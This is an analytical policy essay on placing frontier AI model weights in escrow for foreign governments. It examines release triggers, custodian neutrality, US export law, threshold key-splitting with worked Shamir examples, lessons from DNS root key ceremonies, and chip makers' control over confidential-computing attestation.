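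The mention of a court also leaves a gap, because a government department issued the June 2026 order. A November 2025 agreement between Microsoft and Delos is broader in this respect. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) says the agreement should keep business running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* describes a memorandum of understanding that applies when a non-European government restricts those services for specific European customers. A ban on all foreigners, like the one in June, might not fit that wording. Bloomberg Law's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) adds that the beneficiaries are Delos's government clients, and Techzine reported that Delos was still under construction and had no revenue.

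It is unclear whether the Swiss repository is in use. In an account of its services in Switzerland, Microsoft (2026) still wrote that it "will store" the copies there. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), in *One year on*, reported that Microsoft had bound itself, in its contracts with European governments, to fight any suspension order in court. They also described the Delos partnership but did not mention the repository. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, concludes that such measures can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it, but can't prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract.

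Microsoft promised to deposit code but did not mention model weights. Many of the models it offers belong to other developers, and it can grant only the rights it holds in them.

No state-level escrow of frontier weights is publicly known, though governments could have set one up in secret. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes trading limits on extreme risks for access to AI, much like the bargain that a guarantee is meant to support. It suggests gaining access by adapting open models, pooling regional compute and funding open models as public goods, but does not include escrow. A state that wanted an escrow arrangement would have to adapt commercial practice.

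### From deposit to permitted use

Suppose an American company agrees to deposit a model's weights with a custodian in Geneva for a European government. The transfer itself is easy. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer said it would release the weights publicly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 40 minutes.

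The custodian then checks the files' integrity by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, and comparing it with the one the company has signed. A match shows that the files arrived intact, but not that they contain the model the company sells, because the company could have signed and deposited an older or weaker one.

A trial run can expose such a substitution. Engineers load the deposit onto hardware that the company doesn't control, with no connection to its servers, so a missing file or a hidden need for the company's approval becomes obvious. They then test the deposited model and the live service on the same questions. If the live model gets 80 percent right and the deposited one 70 percent, the result proves little with 40 questions each, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about three times in ten.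 With 400 questions each, they would do so only about once in a thousand trials.

Storing a copy of the weights in escrow gives thieves another target. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a five-level scale of weight security from RAND, an American research organisation. When he wrote, no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Protection against the most capable states could take many years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A custodian can reduce this risk by keeping an encrypted copy switched off in a vault with no network connection, whereas an AI company must keep its model running for customers. Staff would still have to open the vault for every test and update. The custodian also needs a second site far from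 the first. According to Stauffacher, attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

When supply stops, the recipient files a claim with evidence that a trigger has occurred. The company responds, and the custodian or a separate panel decides. The recipient may lose weeks of service if release is wrongly refused, but nobody can undo a wrongful release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do only while it hosts a model, including monitoring use, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and revoking access. The company will therefore press for a slow decision, although the recipient will want a fast one.

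One compromise is to release the model in two stages. The custodian first runs it on its own machines and gives the recipient access within days, but hands over the files only after a final ruling. This spares the recipient a long wait and lets the custodian watch for misuse. However, the custodian needs its own chips, which would sit idle in normal times. Running the model also exposes the weights more than storing them does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that even the most advanced protected areas on chips depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

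Release in either form needs a licence that says who may use the model and for what. The licence might let hospitals, utilities and ministries run the model but forbid reselling it, copying it to other states or removing its safeguards. Such terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban in their licence. A government is easier to identify than an anonymous downloader, and it may comply to secure the next deposit, but that incentive is weak if it expects no more deposits.

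The recipient should also insist on a licence that the supplier can't withdraw. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that emerging American federal procurement standards require irrevocable use rights for the government. A foreign government could reasonably ask for the same.

### What the vault has to contain

| Besides the weights | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
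| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered units that the model reads and writes | The model gets the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Configuration | Records the model's structure, number formats and default settings | Engineers can't load the weights, or get poor answers when they do |
| Inference code | Loads the weights onto chips and handles many requests at once | The recipient has to write its own, which may be slower and less reliable |
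| Safety classifiers | Screen requests and answers for misuse | The recipient runs the model with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers had |
| Operating instructions | List hardware needs, software versions, known faults and expected test results | Staff have to rediscover what the company already knew |

Codekeeper also lists training data and prompt libraries as assets an AI escrow may cover. The recipient will want the prompts, because a model's standing instructions shape its answers. The recipient doesn't need the training data just to run the model, and asking for it would give the company another reason to refuse. The low-level software that drives the chips belongs to the chip maker, so a complete deposit may need the chip maker as a second depositor.

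The safety classifiers matter more than their place on the list suggests. Anthropic said it defended Fable with safeguards that made jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and with monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks. It kept customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate. Escrow can provide the classifiers but not the people who respond to their alerts. A recipient that received only the weights might therefore get something closer to Mythos, which has looser safeguards, than to Fable. It would need its own monitoring staff to prevent that.

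### Release triggers

The simplest trigger is a measurable outage. The contract might require release of the weights after 72 consecutive hours in which most requests fail. A supplier could defeat that rule by restoring service for one hour in every 72, leaving the recipient without the model almost 99 percent of the time. Counting total downtime over a month closes that loophole, but the supplier can still slow the service or replace the model with a weaker one without causing an outage. The recipient can also fake an outage by blocking the supplier's servers at its own border. Measurements from several countries would expose this, so the custodian should use independent measurements rather than figures from either side. The threshold also has to be longer than an accidental outage, such as Starlink's worldwide failure, which lasted a few hours in July 2025.

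A trigger based on a legal order against the supplier can work faster, because the custodian only has to read a document. But the order may be secret, or there may be no order at all. In July 2025 the EU put Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on a sanctions list. Within days Microsoft suspended services that Nayara used, including email. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence that the EU had told Microsoft to do so, and concluded that the company probably acted without waiting for an order, to avoid breaking the general sanctions rules. A trigger that required an order addressed to the supplier would not have helped Nayara. Governments can also ask a company privately to stop, which leaves no document to show the custodian.

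This trigger has to cover cutoffs that result from a law, a listing or official pressure, and the supplier should have to state promptly why it stopped. The trigger should exclude orders from the recipient's own government. Otherwise a recipient could get the weights by having one of its regulators suspend the service.

Insolvency is an easy trigger to prove once a court has opened proceedings. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most frontier AI companies carry a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate, so a failure is plausible. But a company in trouble can neglect its customers for months before it files, and its creditors will resist releasing the weights, which may be its most valuable asset. Its home government might also arrange a sale to another company, which would keep the service running under an owner the recipient never chose. The trigger is useless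 against a political cutoff, since a government can stop a profitable company from serving foreigners.

A tribunal can consider problems that the other triggers miss, such as a secretly degraded model or a price rise meant to drive the recipient away. It can also reject a false claim. But the supplier can spend months disputing the tribunal's authority or the choice of arbitrators. Some arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator who can rule within about two weeks, though a supplier under a government order may refuse to comply. It will probably argue that obeying its own country's law was not a breach, and many commercial contracts would support that argument.

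The best release system would combine a fast trigger with a tribunal. An outage or a legal order would start temporary service on the custodian's machines, and the tribunal would decide afterwards whether the recipient should get the files permanently.

### Whether a custodian can stay neutral

A custodian can fail by refusing to release the weights when it should, or by letting someone take them improperly. A commercial escrow agent is exposed to the first danger because it depends on banks, insurers and software. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, went bankrupt in April 2022 although it was solvent and the EU had not directly sanctioned it. American and British sanctions on the parent had led other banks to block its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers told it they could no longer provide support. An escrow agent aware of this case would hesitate to release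 an American model against the US government's wishes.

Moving the agent to a neutral country does not remove the pressure if the agent still depends on dollars. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank that was appealing against a Swiss order revoking its licence. The measure never became final, but Chavez recounts that the day after the proposal, facing the loss of dollar access, MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation.

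The Swiss government could run a vault itself and would be much harder to ruin than a private custodian. But it has exports and trade talks to protect, and the supplier's home state can threaten those without mentioning the vault. Swiss neutrality in wartime is a poor guide to how the government would respond to such threats.

An international organisation has no exports to protect and can have a legal duty to all its members, but those members may include the supplier's home state. It also depends on others for money, staff and equipment. This dependence became a problem for the International Criminal Court after the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. Reports said that Khan lost his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected that testimony,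 after reports that the company had warned the court to cut him off or lose service entirely. Microsoft has maintained that it never suspended services to the court, but the American sanctions clearly put the court's access to its own email at risk.

A custodian in the recipient's own territory is the least likely to refuse to release the weights, because the recipient's courts can order it to. But the recipient's government could also seize the weights without waiting for a trigger, so for the supplier, depositing them there is close to handing them over.

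An international organisation with its own building, machines and reserve fund looks like the best of these choices, provided it uses no service that the supplier's home state can cut off. A commercial agent looks the weakest, despite its experience, because a private firm can rarely survive losing its bank.

### How export law reaches a vault abroad

American export controls can follow an item after it has left the United States. The letter that partly eased the restrictions on 26 June removed the need for a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to an approved list of recipients (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Sending weights from California to Geneva would be an export, passing them from Geneva to Paris a reexport, and giving them to a ministry in Bern an in-country transfer. A custodian could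 therefore need American permission even if no American took part in the release.

American rules can apply to things that were never in the United States. Brookings notes that they cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology. The United States can't send police into a Swiss vault, but it can fine the custodian's American affiliates, forbid companies to supply the custodian, or put the custodian on a sanctions list.

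Reddie thinks it is still debatable whether existing law lets the government treat access to a model on an American server as an export. Escrow would make the government's case easier, because the files themselves would cross a border. Publicly released weights have so far escaped export controls, partly because nobody can contain them after release. A private deposit has no such protection, so it may be more exposed to those controls than either an API or a public release.

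Other countries may reject the American rules. India's government responded to the Nayara case by saying that it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions". A recipient could likewise pass a law requiring the custodian to release the weights. The custodian would then break one country's law whatever it did, and would probably obey the country that could hurt it more.

An international organisation can avoid part of this conflict through a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the state where it has its offices. Such agreements generally bar the host's police from entering the premises without consent and protect the organisation's archives and property from seizure. They also usually shield it from lawsuits and protect staff in their official work. An agreement could specify that this protection covers weights the organisation holds but doesn't own.

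The agreement binds the host, but it doesn't require the supplier's home state to allow the deposit or later updates. It also doesn't require banks, cloud companies or chip makers to keep serving the organisation, as the trouble over Khan's email suggests, or protect the recipient from penalties once it has the weights. The custodian's immunity can also hurt the recipient, because a court may be unable to order the custodian to release anything. The escrow contract therefore needs to commit the custodian to binding arbitration.

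### The June order as a test

If an escrow for Fable 5 had existed on 12 June 2026, with a European government as recipient and a custodian in Geneva, the result would have depended heavily on which release trigger applied.

| Trigger | When it would have taken effect | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of 72 hours | Monday evening, 15 June | Anthropic's other models were still available |
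| Legal order against the supplier | Friday evening, 12 June | The same order restricts release to foreigners |
| Insolvency | Never | Anthropic was not insolvent |
| Tribunal's finding of breach | About 29 June with an emergency arbitrator, otherwise months later | The company stopped because the law required it |

The legal-order trigger would have worked best, because Anthropic announced the directive on the day it arrived. The outage trigger would have taken just three days longer, but only if the contract guaranteed Fable by name. If the contract had promised "a comparable model", Anthropic could have argued that Claude Opus 4.8 qualified.

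Release would probably have been unlawful under American law. The directive barred every foreign national from the model, and the later letter implies that transfers abroad needed a licence. A Swiss or French court might have disagreed, but the custodian and its staff would have acted at their own risk. Anthropic couldn't safely have helped them either, for example by supplying a missing password. A licence for the escrow, granted before the deposit, would have strengthened the recipient's case. But Chavez notes that under existing American rules the government can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Washington would have had to give up that power for the escrow, by treaty or by statute, before 12 June.

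There was also very little time to make the deposit, because the order came three days after Fable's launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. If the contract had allowed a month for deposit and testing, the vault would have held an older model, perhaps one that Anthropic was still selling. A useful deposit would have had to be made and tested before the launch. That would have put the newest weights abroad before the public had seen the model, which neither Anthropic nor Washington would have accepted easily.

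Even if the escrow had held the right files, the recipient would have needed hardware to run them. Holding 2.8 terabytes of weights in memory takes at least 20 NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, and serving a whole country takes many more. A government with a data centre and a trained team might have had the model working within days. A government that had to find chips first would probably still have been looking when Fable returned on 1 July. Escrow might have helped foreign users of Mythos more, because their wait was longer.

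On these facts, escrow would have given the recipient a faster claim but probably not a lawful or usable model. It would help more in a cutoff lasting months, if the deposit was complete, the hardware was ready and the supplier's home state had approved release in advance.

The recipient could save some time by keeping the encrypted files in its own data centre and leaving only the decryption key in Geneva. The custodian would then send a short string of characters instead of terabytes of data. But American export rules generally treat handing over a key that unlocks controlled technology much like handing over the technology itself, so the custodian would face the same legal risk, and the US government would still have only one office to pressure.

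## Splitting the decryption key among several states

A threshold scheme splits the decryption key among n custodians so that any k of them can unlock the weights together, but fewer than k can't. This removes the single office that a government could pressure. No custodian can release the model alone, or block its release alone if k is smaller than n.

### Why custodians split only the key

The supplier encrypts the weights once with a random key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and the recipient stores the encrypted file. After the key arrives, a machine that decrypts one gigabyte per second can unlock Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes in about 47 minutes.

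States could divide the weights instead of the key. A comment under *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests distributing encrypted chunks of the weights among the members of a joint AI project. If each member holds a different chunk and nobody keeps copies, the model can't be reassembled when one member refuses to release its chunk. A threshold scheme applied to the weights avoids this, but each share is then as large as the model, while a share of the key is about 32 bytes. Nine custodians would store about 25 terabytes in total and would have to transfer terabytes again for every update.

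### Shamir's scheme

In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The key is the polynomial's value at x = 0, and each custodian receives its value at a different nonzero point.

A small case with k = 3 shows the steps. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is 5, and the dealer (the party that creates the shares) picks two random coefficients, 3 and 2:

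f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x².

The first custodian gets f(1) = 10. The second gets f(2) = 19, which leaves 2, and the third gets f(3) = 32, which leaves 15. The dealer can add more custodians by computing f(4), f(5) and so on, and any three can still recover the secret. For the first three, the formula is

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 3·10 − 3·2 + 15 = 39,

and 39 leaves 5.

Two custodians learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares. If the first two combine their shares, 10 and 2, they get 24 plus an unknown third share. Each of the 17 possible values of that share gives a different secret, so every secret from 0 to 16 remains equally likely. More computing power doesn't help them. A real scheme replaces 17 with a prime of about 77 digits.

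### Dishonest dealers and stolen shares

A dealer who wanted release to fail could give the third custodian 14 instead of 15. Recovery would then produce 4, and nobody would notice until the recipient needed the model. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. The dealer publishes the coefficients in disguise, as powers of a public number g chosen so that g¹⁷ = 1. (Modulo 103, the number 64 has this property.) Everyone sees g⁵, g³ and g² as plain numbers. The third custodian computes

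g⁵ · (g³)³ · (g²)⁹ = g³²,

which equals g¹⁵ because g¹⁷ = 1. A share of 15 passes the check and a share of 14 fails. With numbers this small, anyone could find the exponents by trial, but at full size no known method can do so in practice on ordinary computers. The check shows that the shares fit together. It can't show that the key opens the right model, so the custodians still need the trial run that any escrow deposit requires.

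The custodians can also create the key without a dealer. Each one picks a random number and sends shares of it to the others, and the key is the sum of these numbers. If three custodians pick 4, 9 and 9, the sum is 22, which leaves a key of 5 after dividing by 17. Nobody computes that sum. Each custodian adds up the shares it has received, and the total is its share of the key. A company that deposits its own model already has the weights, so it hardly matters if it also knows the key. The method is valuable when several companies use the same custodians, because none of them would want a rival to have run the setup.

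The custodians also need to replace the shares regularly, since a thief might steal one this year and another next year. They jointly create a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0 and add it to the old polynomial. Suppose they add 4x + x². The new shares are 15, 14 and 2, and the formula still gives 3·15 − 3·14 + 2 = 5. A thief who has the first two old shares and the third new one gets 30 − 6 + 2 = 26, which leaves 9 instead of 5. Refreshing works only if the custodians destroy their old shares, and nobody outside a state can verify that it has done so.

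### Unlocking without assembling the key

Plain secret sharing is vulnerable when the key is rebuilt, because whoever collects k shares sees the whole key. Threshold decryption avoids this with two layers of keys. The supplier encrypts each model with a new file key, then encrypts the file key with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt. Only the matching private key can decrypt the file key, and the custodians hold shares of that private key.

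In one common version, the locked file key comes with a number c, and unlocking it requires c raised to the power of the private key. Each custodian raises c to the power of its own share and sends only the result. With the original shares from above, the recipient receives c¹⁰, c² and c¹⁵ and combines them with the same multipliers, 3, −3 and 1:

(c¹⁰)³ · (c²)⁻³ · c¹⁵ = c³⁹ = c⁵.

With c = 64 and arithmetic modulo 103, the three results are 100, 79 and 30, which combine to give 64⁵ = 93. The recipient can now unlock this file key without learning that the private key is 5. The custodians can use the same private key for the next deposit, and the supplier can lock every new version of the model without their help.

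A large enough quantum computer could break this version, and a thief can copy an encrypted file now to decrypt when such a computer exists. Cryptographers are developing replacements based on lattices, mathematical structures thought to resist quantum computers. Cini, Lai and Woo, in an abstract published by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), write that existing lattice schemes of this kind all have at least one drawback, such as very large decryption shares or security proofs that assume a weaker attacker. Large shares would probably be acceptable with nine custodians, but a proof that assumes a weaker attacker would not.

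### Choosing k

In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n custodians can release the weights, and any n − k + 1 can block release. In a six-of-nine scheme, six can release and four can block. Raising k makes theft and premature release harder, but it also makes it easier to block a release.

The table assumes nine custodians, each with a 90 percent chance of being available and willing when a valid claim arrives. The last column assumes a thief has a 10 percent chance of getting each share.

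| Shares needed | Custodians who can block | Chance that enough respond | Chance that a thief gets enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | over 99.99% | 1 in 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 | 4 | 99.2% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 7 | 3 | 94.7% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 9 | 1 | 38.7% | 1 in a billion |

On these figures, a six-of-nine threshold looks excellent as a guarantee of access, and nine-of-nine looks hopeless. But the figures assume that custodians become unavailable independently of one another. That is reasonable for illness or a broken lock, but not for political pressure, because a supplier state that wants to stop a release can press every custodian at once.

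Suppose each custodian is still available 90 percent of the time, but half of the absences have a shared cause that stops all nine at once. At least six of the nine then respond 94.9 percent of the time, and failure is about six times as likely as it would be if absences were independent. Adding custodians barely helps, since success can never exceed 95 percent while the shared cause remains. If all nine vaults need dollar accounts, for example, losing access to those accounts may stop them all. Similarly, if all nine store their shares in the same model of device, a flaw in that model could expose every share to theft.

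A designer should therefore choose custodian states that differ from one another. Five states with different alliances, banks and equipment may be more useful than nine close allies of the supplier state, though they might also be slower to agree on a legitimate release.

### Two-thirds of nine founding members

The philosopher William MacAskill applies this idea to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), as part of a plan for a joint project to build AI able to do essentially all economically useful work. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill describes the note as closer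 to work in progress than a finished publication and expects many of its details to be wrong.

He wants to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself. Requiring six of the nine states to agree would do that in theory, since the United States alone could neither decrypt the weights nor prevent the others from doing so. The five English-speaking members, which already share intelligence, could together block decryption but would need a sixth state to carry it out. The other four, which he chose for their importance to chip production, could also block it together.

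The other members' chances get worse if Washington objects, because six of the remaining eight must then cooperate to decrypt the weights. If each does so with probability 0.9, they succeed 96 percent of the time. If American pressure lowers that probability to 0.6, they succeed about 32 percent of the time. Some drop is likely because all eight have close security ties to the United States, and Washington can block decryption if only three of them join it.

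The key rule also conflicts with the plan's voting rule. Decisions to deploy a model or release its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States would have a legal veto, but the cryptography would not enforce it. The United States would presumably notice before signing that six other founders could decrypt the weights without its consent.

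The scheme would give little protection to countries outside the project. Forethought proposes cheap, restricted API access for those that stop training frontier models, but gives them no share of the key. They would depend on nine governments instead of one, which is an improvement only if the nine are willing to disagree. With four of the nine shares, recipients could block decryption but not obtain access. With six, they could release the weights whenever they liked, which would in effect hand over the model. Any split between these two needs some custodians who belong to neither side.

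### Sixteen years of root key ceremonies

The internet's domain name system is the best-documented case of international shared control over a key. The system translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. A master key signs the records at its top level, the root, so that computers can detect forged answers. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate, PTI.

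Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven officers must take part to activate the hardware that holds the root key. A separate group of seven people holds shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild it. None of these people may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the American company that helps run the root. The share holders must prove every year that they still have their shares, and the policy requires written procedures for lost shares and absent holders. The policy also includes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, 11223344, so the protection comes from who has the cards.

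Each of the two sites has its own seven officers. The 21 current officers and share holders come from 17 countries, including China, Tanzania, Chile and Sri Lanka, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Only two of the seven backup share holders are American, too few to block a recovery. Only four of the 21 have served since 2010. Staff have had to replace the rest, and a state escrow would face the same turnover among officials. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records that staff reissued the share holders' cards at the April 2024 ceremony, when two share holders changed.

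The same list includes 58 numbered ceremonies between June 2010 and July 2025, usually four a year. In February 2020 a safe would not open because its lock had failed. Kim Davies, the head of PTI, says in an account presented in Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling into the safe took about 20 hours over two days. The ceremony took place four days late. The people with the right credentials couldn't reach the equipment, even though nobody had lost a share or refused to help.

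The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, because the officers couldn't travel. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet, with the worst effects possible in July (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). Staff considered having officers send in the keys to their deposit boxes, or drilling the boxes open. On the operators' mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

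ICANN used a version of the first option. Four representatives transferred their credentials to its staff, and they and others followed the ceremony by video. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, each set went to a different staff member, and only seven people were in the room. They produced signatures for nine months instead of three, so the next ceremony could wait until February 2021. ICANN acknowledged that spreading the holders around the world, which normally reduces risk, had become an obstacle.

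This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, but it gave the credentials to employees of the organisation that the rules were meant to check. The representatives agreed to it, and the ceremony was public. An AI escrow is likely to face similar pressure in an emergency, when letting the central staff hold the shares "just this once" will sound reasonable. It would be better to decide beforehand who may act for an absent custodian.

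Hardware can also disrupt the schedule. Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that staff created a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it because the devices that held it were reaching the end of their support. Its replacement took over on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN said that the change had gone as planned, but that it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected.

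No government has made a determined attempt to stop a root key ceremony, so the key's record is little evidence of how the system would withstand political pressure. Kühne notes that both ceremony sites are in the United States, one in California and one in Virginia. ICANN's key holders are spread around the world, but they need the machines at these sites, and a hostile US administration could close the sites or deny the key holders visas.

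### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its election for officers on Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association's announcement, copied in *When your security is too secure*, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that recovering the result was technically impossible.

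The association had required all three trustees to take part in decryption so that no two could collude to read votes. heise online's *WTF* observes that a group of professional cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. The association reran the election with a system that required only two of three trustees, and DIGIT reports that it also replaced the trustee and tightened its written procedures. If each trustee is available with probability 0.9, the change raises the chance of successful decryption from 73 to 97 percent, but it also allows any two trustees to read the votes.

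An election can be rerun if too many key shares are lost, but a recipient of escrowed weights would need a new deposit from a supplier that has already stopped helping. The custodians should therefore test their shares regularly by jointly unlocking a harmless file, as the holders of the root key's shares do, although a custodian that has secretly decided to refuse a real request could still pass every test.

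### After the weights are unlocked

The root key stays inside its hardware, and the officers must meet again for each new set of signatures. They can withhold the next set if they object to how somebody used the last one. Custodians of model weights can't rely on withholding their shares of the decryption key in this way, because a machine has to load the decrypted weights into memory to run a model at normal speed, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. A copy works without the custodians, even if they refresh or destroy their shares.

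The party likely to copy the weights is also powerful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A state that hosts the data centre doesn't need to break in, since it can send officials inside. MacAskill's plan would give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. A kill switch could stop those machines, but it couldn't erase a copy of the weights already made.

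Threshold schemes are therefore good at controlling the first release of the weights but not what happens afterwards. Because a release cannot be undone, a supplier worried about misuse or resale will press for a high k, so that more states must agree before the weights can be decrypted.

### Running a model without decrypting it

Cryptography offers two ways to avoid that moment. In multiparty computation, several parties each hold shares of the weights and of the user's question. They compute shares of the answer together, and no party sees the weights. Addition is fast because each party can add its own shares, but multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages. The functions between a model's layers require many such exchanges.

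If one token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, takes 2,000 successive exchanges between parties on different continents, and each exchange is delayed by a tenth of a second, the network delay alone is 200 seconds per token. Putting the machines in one building removes most of that delay, but the host state can then seize them all.

Measured speeds are also low. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, among three parties and needed about five minutes per token. At that speed, a reply of 200 tokens takes almost 17 hours, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters. The method also assumed that no two of the three parties would collude. *SIGMA* (Gupta et al., 2023) completed one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under a minute by using graphics chips and doing much of the work in advance. Researchers have since improved on both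 results, but no company is known to serve a frontier model this way.

Homomorphic encryption lets one machine calculate directly on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer. It needs fewer messages but far more computation, often thousands of times as much as ordinary inference or more, and the encrypted numbers take up much more memory. At a slowdown of 10,000, an answer that normally takes ten seconds takes about 28 hours. Much of the research encrypts only the user's question, which protects the user's privacy but leaves the weights readable on the server. Encrypting both takes even more computation.

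Even a fast version would require the custodians to help decrypt every answer or take part in every calculation, so in a six-of-nine scheme any four could stop the service on any day. The supplier would like this because the custodians could respond to misuse, but the recipient could still be cut off, by the custodians instead of the supplier. At present the method is too slow for a large model. The practical alternative is to decrypt the weights inside a protected part of a chip, which again gives the chip's maker a role in the arrangement.

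## The chip maker's remaining control over protected computing

Confidential computing means running software in a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter. A country could use it to run a foreign model in its own data centre. Its staff could send questions and read answers but not copy the weights, which would be decrypted only inside the protected area. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, hope that such a system could one day give a state "irrevocable private black box access" to a leading developer's model, while assuring the developer that the state can't spread the model or remove its safeguards.

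A custodian in Geneva can't see what a machine in Warsaw is doing, so it relies on attestation before releasing a key. Attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the chip and its software. The custodian trusts the statement because the chip's maker vouches for the key that signed it. The maker's own key is therefore the root of trust, on which all later checks depend.

### From the factory to the decryption key

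A session on an NVIDIA data-centre chip goes roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fixes a private key in the chip. Each chip has a different one, and no software is supposed to be able to read it out.
2. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone who has NVIDIA's root certificate can now tell that a signature comes from a genuine NVIDIA chip.
3. When the machine starts, the chip checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It refuses to run firmware without that signature.
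4. The chip measures itself by computing hashes of what it has loaded. According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the firmware, parts of the driver and the hardware's configuration.
5. The custodian's software sends a fresh random number. The chip puts this number and the measurements into a report and signs it, so the recipient can't pass off an old report as a new one.
6. A verifier checks the signature and the certificate, asks whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has signed.
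7. If everything matches, the decryption key goes to the protected area over an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes this step for encrypted models, whose key a broker releases only after it has evaluated the evidence.

The machine's main processor has to pass similar checks. Intel describes its own service verifying the processor while NVIDIA's service verifies the AI chip. AMD's role is broadly similar for its server processors, since it certifies the chips and signs their firmware. A recipient that buys from AMD instead of Intel depends on a different company, but all three makers are American and answer to the same government.

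Splitting the decryption key among several states doesn't solve this problem. If nine custodians all ask NVIDIA whether a chip is genuine, NVIDIA can stop all nine with a single refusal.

### Where the maker can end access

A government with authority over the maker could order any of the steps in this table.

| What the maker does | Effect on the recipient | What still works offline |
|---|---|---|
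| Revokes the chip's certificate | Verifiers reject a chip that works perfectly well | Checking signatures against stored certificates, though this can't reveal a new revocation |
| Closes its verification service, or refuses one customer | The verifier gets no current certificate status and no new reference values | Comparing measurements with saved reference values |
| Raises the required security level | The chip fails until it has newer firmware | Applying the old level, at the risk of accepting a known flaw |
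| Stops signing firmware updates | The chip keeps its present firmware and any flaws in it | Installing updates that the maker has already signed |

NVIDIA's certificate service reports a certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, was valid for one day. The certificate used to sign it was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026. If a chip's certificate is revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement, which might be hard for a recipient in dispute with Washington.

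NVIDIA also announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require an access key, tied to a customer account, to use the services, and would sharply slow down requests without one. Anyone who sells a service based on NVIDIA's attestation needs a commercial licence. During a check, NVIDIA collects the customer's internet address and the chip's unique identity, so it can learn which chips a foreign government is using and get some idea of where they are.

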